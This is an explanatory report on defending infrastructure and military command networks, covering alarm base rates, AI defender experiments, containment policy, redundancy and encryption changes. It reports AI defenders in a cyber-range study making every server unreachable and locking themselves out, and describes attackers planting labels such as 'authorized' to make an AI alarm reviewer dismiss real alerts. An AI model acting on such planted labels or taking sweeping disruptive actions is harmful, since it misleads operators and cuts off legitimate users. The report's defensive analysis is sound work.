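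For equipment that can't be patched, *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends dividing the network into segments, watching it closely and using firewalls that block known attacks. Lee writes for Cisco, which sells such products, but the advice is sound, because a flaw matters much less if an intruder can't reach it. *AI Attacks on OT*, by the industrial security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues similarly that the only timetable a control system's owner can set is how soon to take the system off the open internet. Doing so would have stopped the July 2026 attacks on American water pumps, which didn't require a new flaw.

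### Ten thousand false alarms

Detection software reads records of logins, connections and commands, and raises an alarm when something matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern. Its main difficulty is that almost all network activity is harmless.

Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. The software detects 99 per cent of hostile events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

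| | Events a day | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | About 10,000 |

The software classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly, but only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours a day, which would require about 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

If each alarm automatically isolated the machine involved for ten minutes, the average machine on a network of 2,000 would be cut off five times a day, for 50 minutes in all, and nearly always because of a false alarm. An attacker could not easily cause that much disruption. In a control room, some of the machines cut off would be the operators' displays.

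Further checks help a great deal if they are independent. Suppose a second check, such as whether the account's owner is at work, confirms 99 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones. A third check of the same quality leaves about 10 real alarms and one false one. But checks often fail together. An engineer repairing a substation at three in the morning may send unusual commands from an unusual account and place, so several checks may confirm the same false alarm.

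Operators can also accept a less sensitive detector, because an intrusion usually consists of many events and noticing one may be enough. If all ten hostile events belong to one intruder and the software catches only half of them on average, the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If the lower sensitivity cut the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. A careful intruder is harder to catch than this suggests, because whatever hides one action will often hide the rest.

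A language model can take over some of the checking by reading each alarm along with the maintenance schedule and the account's history. This is risky because attackers write part of what it reads. The FBI noted in its alert of 5 December that attackers' requests may carry harmless-looking labels such as "authorized" and "security-scan". If the model accepted such a label as true, it would dismiss a real alarm.

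### AI defenders against an AI attacker

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) has the best public measurements of AI detecting and containing an intruder. The researchers put AI defenders into cyber ranges while an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, was attacking them. The defenders could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop programs and isolate machines. Some defenders also used Opus 4.6, and others used alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

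In one set of tests, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", files planted on the target machines.

| Defence | Flags taken on a network of 6 machines | Flags taken on a network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender in charge of all machines | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine made little difference because the attacker went through an identical one next to it. A defender in charge of the whole network stopped the attacker completely, and on the larger network this cost as little as $1.31 in model fees.

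On the 30 machines, the successful defenders stopped the attacks by setting firewalls to refuse connections, which made every server unreachable. The paper counts this as complete prevention and doesn't report whether legitimate users could still work. On a command network, making every server unreachable might have the same effect as a successful attack.

The other tests used two more realistic ranges, an office network and a military-style one. The defender started 30 minutes early, with a full map and the administrators' passwords.

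| | Office network | Military-style network |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 11 of 13 machines taken in 4 hours 11 minutes | 16 machines taken in about 48 hours |
| Opus 4.6 defending | 6 taken in 12 hours 9 minutes, attacker detected after about 2 hours | None taken in 6 hours 53 minutes, attacker detected after 32 minutes |
| alias2-mini defending | 11 taken in 4 hours 45 minutes, attacker detected after about 20 minutes | None taken in 4 hours 39 minutes, attacker never detected |

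The difference between 48 hours and 4 is smaller than it looks. The 48 hours are the total for five sessions, which the researchers also used to compare ways of organising the attacker. The 4 hours are the better of two sessions, which together lasted a little over 9 hours. The military-style network was still clearly harder to attack. In its first undefended session, which lasted about 4 hours, the attacker took only three machines. That session is a fairer comparison for the defended runs than the full 48 hours.

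Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that AI defenders cut the attacker's success *to* between 0 and 55 per cent. (A later paper by Balassone and colleagues gives this as a cut *by* 0 to 55 per cent, which is a different claim.) The 55 per cent comes from the office network, where the attacker took 6 machines against an AI defender and 11 without one. The range leaves out the weaker defences, such as alias2-mini on the office network, where the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

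On the office network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands used to set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to that system and read them. Within about four and a half hours, it had copied the network's whole password database, so the tripled time to full compromise overstates how long the defender held out.

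The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker sooner, but then locked itself out for the rest of the run by disabling password logins on its own machine without first installing a key. On the military-style network, it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were already in place, kept the attacker out.

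Only the Opus 4.6 defender on the military-style network fully succeeded. It noticed the scans after 32 minutes and had blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent six hours failing to get round the block. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which made it easier to detect than a patient spy would be. The paper also gives no rate of false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the same defender would interfere with legitimate work in a busy control room.

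Each of these combinations ran only once on the two realistic ranges. But the results fit Balassone and colleagues' 20 later runs, in which the network's barriers also mattered more than the model defending it.

An AI defender can give an attacker a way into the network, because it holds the passwords to everything. In an early run, the attacker took the administrators' passwords from the defender's written instructions, which it found on a computer both agents were using. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

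### What should happen without a person

The argument for automatic containment is speed. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a short guide for organisations, cites one firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that the fastest quarter of intruders were stealing data within 72 minutes. The successful defender in the ranges needed 48 minutes from start to finish, and a response that needs a manager's approval overnight will often take longer.

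In its alert of 5 December, the FBI advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review these actions afterwards. But it says any internal system that reads untrusted outside information, such as emails or invoices, must be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval.

An AI defender seems to fall under both rules. It has to act quickly, but it also reads text that attackers wrote, and isolating a machine means changing settings. *Countershift 01* suggests resolving this conflict by letting containment run automatically when conditions that people set beforehand are met. A fixed rule could suspend an account that logs in from two continents within ten minutes, regardless of the accompanying text. A language model could propose any further action to a person.

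The threshold for responding to an uncertain suspect, C / (B + C), also applies to alarms, where C is the harm of a wrong action and B is the gain from a right one. If wrongly suspending a clerk's account does 1 unit of harm and stopping a real intruder there prevents 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. A single alarm in the earlier example has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, which is too low to act on, but an alarm that also passes the second check has a chance of about 9 per cent, which is high enough. If wrongly cutting a substation's data link does as much harm as an intruder would, the threshold is 50 per cent, and only an alarm that passes all three checks justifies cutting the link.

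| Action | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address or limit repeated requests | Software, with an automatic expiry | A mistake does little harm and ends by itself |
| Suspend an ordinary account and end its open sessions | Software, on signs agreed beforehand | The owner can phone for help, while an intruder could use the delay |
| Stop a program that is erasing files | Software | The damage is permanent and takes seconds |
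| Isolate one office computer | Software, up to a set number an hour | Other computers can do the work, and the limit contains a faulty rule |
| Change passwords or firewall rules across a network | A person, with a tested way back in | AI defenders have locked themselves out this way |
| Patch a controller | A person, after testing | The patch may stop the equipment |
| Cut the link between a control centre and its substations | The operator on duty, on written conditions | Operators lose sight of the equipment |
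| Stop a pump or turbine | The plant's operators, apart from existing safety systems | The safe choice depends on the physical process |
| Disconnect a missile-warning sensor or a military command link | A commander | The gap may hide an attack or look like the start of one |

The attack on the larger Polish heating plant shows the value of leaving the third of these actions to software. Security software stopped the wiper there. If it had needed approval first, the wiper would have destroyed the files before the request arrived.

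The FBI's guide advises starting with narrow, reversible protections and testing that someone can undo them. It leaves any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person with authority over that service. That person should name a deputy and write down in advance when to take the service offline. For some industrial systems, the guide recommends a restricted mode, open only to known users and approved networks, instead of a full shutdown. This matters because few operators can manage for long without their computers. In a survey cited by The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

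Human approval is useful only if the person has time to judge. Someone who must approve 10,000 isolations a day will soon approve them all without looking. The isolations are then effectively automatic, although the person is still held responsible for them.

### Does AI favour the defender?

The traditional view is that attackers have the edge because, as Just Security puts it, they need one way in, while defenders have to close them all. The case that AI will reverse this depends on a program having a finite number of flaws. If defenders can find and fix nearly all of them before release, attackers will have little left to use. Anthropic, which sells the models that would do this work, expects software to end up much safer after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

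*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. To see why, consider a toy version in which a system has 100 flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender independently fixes each with probability d. The attacker can then use 100 × a × (1 − d) of the flaws on average.

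| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes the same share | Usable flaws if the defender always fixes 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 99% | 1 | 89 |

Defenders come out of a bad period safer only if they keep pace; otherwise they just become more exposed. Even if the average number of usable flaws is down to one, an attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one, so a well-funded defender still needs barriers and detection.

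Murphy and Stone argue that most organisations are closer to the last column. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Such businesses have often escaped attack because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets. With AI agents, each extra attack takes little effort, which removes that protection. Industrial plants have also relied on their equipment being too specialised for most hackers to bother with. Experts quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say AI is lowering that barrier too.

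Both arguments can be right, but about different organisations. A large software company can check its code with AI every night, while a town's water utility may have nobody to install the resulting fixes. A small utility can afford the AI, since a defender in the ranges cost a few dollars an hour, but it lacks someone to test the patch, approve the shutdown and notice when the defender has locked everyone out.

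Some of the most useful repairs don't need AI. In the undefended attack on the office network, the attacker relied on default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools at every step, and exploited no software flaw. A utility can change a factory password without waiting for the annual shutdown, and CISA scans American infrastructure operators' systems from outside for free.

In a national crisis, a military base with an excellent network may still depend on weaker organisations, such as a small local company that supplies its water and electricity. Governments that want to protect command would therefore probably gain more from paying for staff and shared monitoring at such companies than from giving a better AI model to a headquarters that already has a good one.

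## How can command continue when the networks fail?

No defence stops every intruder or fault, so the people who run a command network also need ways to keep working after losing part of it. They commonly use six measures, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | A cut cable or a jammed satellite | The routes share a hidden weakness |
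| Separate office and control networks | An intruder who gets in through email or a staff account | Someone adds a connection between the two for convenience |
| One-way links | Commands coming in from outside | Engineers can't send repairs that way either |
| Manual operation | Computers that are down or that nobody trusts | There are too few trained people |
| Prepared isolation from outside networks | An intrusion or a faulty update from elsewhere | The network needs an outside service that nobody listed |
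| Rehearsed recovery | A long outage after an attack wipes machines | The attack wipes the backups too |

### Why extra routes can disappoint

Suppose a headquarters can reach a base by two fibre lines and a satellite link, and each route fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that disables all three. The chance of losing contact becomes

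0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times as high.

| Routes | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 6.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Four | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| Three, plus an old radio that fails 30% of the time but doesn't share the common cause | 0.03% | 1.5% |

Adding a fourth route of the usual kind barely reduces the risk, but adding a radio that works differently cuts it by more than two-thirds, even if the radio is unreliable.

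A single fault can disable both a main link and its backup if they depend on the same supplier. On 24 July 2025, a software failure at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and units had to fly missions without sharing video. Spare Starlink terminals would not have helped, because they connect to the same service.

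A network can take longer to repair when its engineers depend on it to communicate. The Canadian telephone company Rogers lost its network in July 2022, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Many of its engineers used Rogers phones, so they had trouble reaching one another until they got SIM cards from competitors.

A fault in one version of a supplier's software can disrupt several companies' networks at once. In December 2018, an expired security certificate in software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson cut off mobile data for O2 customers in Britain and disrupted SoftBank's network in Japan on the same day. Competing networks also depend on the same electricity supply. During the Iberian blackout of 2025, mobile networks gradually lost service over the afternoon as the batteries at their masts ran down.

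There is no public case of one AI model disabling several parts of a command network, but buyers could easily create the conditions for it by choosing products from two companies that run on the same underlying model. A headquarters that thinks it has a backup may then have two products with the same weakness. To find out, it would have to ask each seller which model the product uses.

Backups can fail together too. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk, including about 150 servers that held its directory of users and machines. The servers constantly copied one another, so Maersk had assumed it would never lose them all. One copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The link from Ghana was too slow to transfer the data, so employees flew it to Britain. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers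 in ten days. A backup deliberately kept offline would have served just as well.

### Cutting the connections

Separating office computers from control equipment helps only if operators can quickly check that the separation has worked. In May 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company had no evidence that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline down as a precaution and did not restart it for five days. Petrol stations ran out of fuel even though the equipment was unharmed.

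A one-way link gives more certainty because it relies on hardware. A common design sends light down a fibre to a receiver that has no transmitter, so no software error can open a path back. The receiver can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting data. This works for readings leaving a power station but not for a link that carries orders, because a commander needs to know that the order arrived.

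Prepared isolation means that a utility or a base can disconnect from outside networks and keep working. The hard part is finding every outside service it depends on. Staff may log in through a cloud service, a program may check its licence over the internet every week, and clocks may take their time from satellites. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by almost a second a day if it is not corrected, which is far too much for comparing measurements across a power grid. Engineers can list such dependencies, but they will probably find the last few only by disconnecting the network in an exercise.

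Isolation also cuts off legitimate users. When hostile traffic flooded Estonian websites in 2007, several banks and government bodies blocked connections from abroad. People in Estonia could use the sites again, but customers in other countries could not.

### Working by hand

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work by hand after criminals encrypted its computers in March 2019. Staff worked from printed orders, and retired employees came back to show colleagues how to run some of the machines. The smelters kept producing with extra manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts depended more on computers and was running at about half its normal rate two days after the attack. The company estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner (roughly $35 million to $41 million).

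Manual operation worked, but it produced less and needed more people. Colonial also ran one section of its pipeline manually during the shutdown, though only for a limited time, using fuel already in storage.

Staffing is often the tightest limit. Suppose a power company normally runs 40 important substations from one control room. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees after allowing for holidays and illness. Covering all 40 would take 200 people, or 400 if safety rules require pairs. Few companies employ that many spare switching engineers, so they need to decide in advance which sites to staff.

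Skills also disappear when people stop using them. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 because of worries about relying on GPS. The Ukrainian crews who restored power in 2015 still switched equipment by hand fairly often, which gave them an advantage.

Restarting a dead grid is harder than running a damaged one, because most power stations need electricity from outside to start. In November 2018, the US energy department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rehearsed a restart on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Utility crews tried to restore power while a team playing the attackers interfered. The crews could not trust the readings from their control equipment, so researchers supplied separate sensors and an emergency network. The exercise showed that crews could practise such a recovery under attack, but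 the island's small grid is little guide to how long a whole region would take to recover.

### What nuclear command keeps in reserve

American nuclear command is designed to deliver an order even after losing most of its communications. The part that must survive is called the Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network. Its links can be slow because the orders are short. Hobbyists who listen to American military radio often hear coded messages of about 30 characters, and a link carrying only 50 bits a second could send one in about five seconds.

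The US command system has several kinds of command post because a fixed one is easy to target. According to Cortino and Murphy, the main centres are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, with mobile posts on the ground and in aircraft. The E-4B is a flying headquarters for senior leaders. The E-6B can send orders to submarines by very-low-frequency radio, using a trailing wire several kilometres long as the antenna. It can also launch land-based missiles if their underground control centres cannot.

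Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is always in the air. The US Air Force says only that one is always on alert, which doesn't mean it is flying. In a surprise attack, an aircraft on the ground would have to take off before the missiles arrived. The United States kept a different type of command aircraft in the air continuously from 1961 to 1990.

The United States once had rockets that would broadcast launch orders from space if nothing else worked. Britain has a fallback that needs no communications link. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. The commander would have to infer the government's destruction from silence, so a long communications failure would be dangerous even if the government had survived.

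These reserves protect the ability to give an order much better than the ability to understand what is happening. A slow radio link can carry 30 characters to a submarine, but it can't carry a detailed picture merged from hundreds of sensors to a president in an aircraft. After a heavy attack, a president might therefore be able to launch weapons while knowing little about who had attacked or whether the attack was over.

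### What modernisation gains and gives up

Until 2019, part of the American system for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks and a computer from the 1970s. The officer in charge of it, Jason Rossi, defended its age by saying, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address identifies a machine on the internet or a similar network. Because this system had none, an attacker would have needed physical access or an insider's help.

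Old equipment can still fail, as the faulty chip of 1980 and the badly seated circuit card of 2010 showed. Spare parts and the people who know how to fit them also run out. Hays expects digital replacements to be faster, more resilient and better at exchanging data, but also to bring new vulnerabilities to hacking and jamming, and new weaknesses in the supply chain. Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications onto internet-like networks that may not have been tested for every kind of damage they would have to survive.

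Modernisation can also make communication routes more alike. A telephone line, a radio and a satellite link from different decades have little in common, so one flaw is unlikely to stop all three. If their replacements share software, one flaw may be more likely to stop them all, even if there are more routes. The best protection is probably to keep at least one link that works on different principles, even if it is slow and costs more to maintain.

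The old and new systems will have to work together for years. Cortino and Murphy expect a replacement for the E-6B's submarine communications role in the late 2020s, but no replacement for the E-4B until the mid to late 2030s. Strategic Command has overseen the health of the whole system since 2018, but Hays finds that too many duties still lie with other organisations. As a result, each programme can meet its own requirements without anyone checking whether two supposedly separate links depend on the same part.

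### Talking to the other side

Leaders also need a way to reach an adversary, who may be the only person able to explain a strange radar track or a satellite that has stopped transmitting. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The two governments set up a direct line the following year.

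The Moscow–Washington hotline carried typed text. Text gives translators time, leaves a record and avoids misunderstandings over tone. It also removes the newer danger of someone using AI to imitate a leader's voice. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Accidents cut the cable several times, once when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. In 1971 the two countries agreed to add satellite links, one American-backed and one Soviet, so that neither side depended wholly on the other's equipment.

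To survive an attack, a hotline needs power at both ends, routes that don't share a weakness, and a way to prove who sent each message. Both sides also have to avoid interfering with it, which is harder if it shares satellites or cables with military traffic. A working hotline helps only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. By contrast, India and Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in May 2025 after Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart.

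The Institute for Security and Technology, where Cortino and Murphy work, has proposed a more durable system called CATALINK. Leaders would type short messages into a simple, dedicated device. A network of relays would pass them on over several radio frequencies, using whichever paths still worked. The design would be open, so that rival governments could inspect it without trusting one another. CATALINK would also link several nuclear-armed states, whereas most hotlines connect only two.

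CATALINK would be much more useful when communication links are damaged than when leaders are unwilling to talk. Its many relays would protect it against bombs, but not against a flaw in software they all shared. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted it.

### The encryption may need replacing

Encryption can also be a common cause of failure, because many different links use the same few algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming won't remove them. The companies had told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods.

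American agencies had already warned on 2 December that AI companies had made such discoveries. In a joint statement, NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Operators of military networks would therefore have more reason to worry about it than bank customers.

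Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that even NIST, the American body that sets civilian encryption standards, named none in its statement of 3 December. Outsiders therefore can't tell which command links are at risk. The NSA told operators to remove several algorithms it has not approved, but according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), its guidance doesn't describe them as broken.

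The agencies want organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. These replace the algorithms that machines now use to agree on a secret key and to check digital signatures, which show who sent a message or update and that nobody has altered it. According to Anthropic, the new algorithms rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses of the old ones.

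An attacker who breaks an encryption algorithm can read messages collected earlier, and NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a plan of a base's power supply stays useful for ten years, and the utility needs five years to change its encryption. A copy sent just before the change must stay secret for ten years after that, so the old algorithm has to hold for 15 years from now. An attacker who wants to forge an order, however, must be able to do so while the equipment still accepts the old signatures.

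Long-lived equipment may accept forged signatures for decades. A controller typically checks a signature to confirm that new software comes from its manufacturer. If the checking method is built permanently into a chip, nobody can update it, and an attacker who learned to forge the signature could install his own software. The NSA warns that owners may have to replace such hardware, and advises buyers to choose devices with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

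The new signatures are also much larger. ML-DSA, one of the new standards, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes at its middle security level, while a common older type needs 64. Over an old serial link that carries 960 bytes a second, the new signature takes about 3.4 seconds to send and the old one less than a tenth of a second. The longer delay is acceptable for an overnight software update but not for a breaker command in an emergency.

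Industrial plants could therefore be among the last to change. *CISA's Post-Quantum OT Guidance* (2024) quotes the agency's warning about slow patching, slow hardware replacement and strict procedures. Badami (2026), in *Exploring Gateway Architectures for Quantum-Safe Industrial Networks*, suggests having a gateway at the edge of the network encrypt traffic for devices that can't do it themselves. This protects traffic between sites, but not between the gateway and the device. The gateway also becomes the kind of central point that Schneider warns about.

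| Who must change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US civilian agencies, for their most important systems | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures |
| British organisations, for their highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Accounts differ on the final American deadline for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order in June brought it forward from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish and that the earlier dates cover only important systems.

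The new algorithms may not last either. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing keys. It found no practical way to break them, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Moving to them is still sensible, since quantum computers and the newly found weaknesses both threaten the old algorithms. But the doubt about the new ones strengthens the case for making algorithms easy to change again, as NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends.

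Changing network software in a hurry could cause the failures it is meant to prevent, as the expired Ericsson certificate did. An operator with two separate links can reduce that risk by converting one and running it for a few months before converting the other. If the new software fails, orders can still go over the old link.
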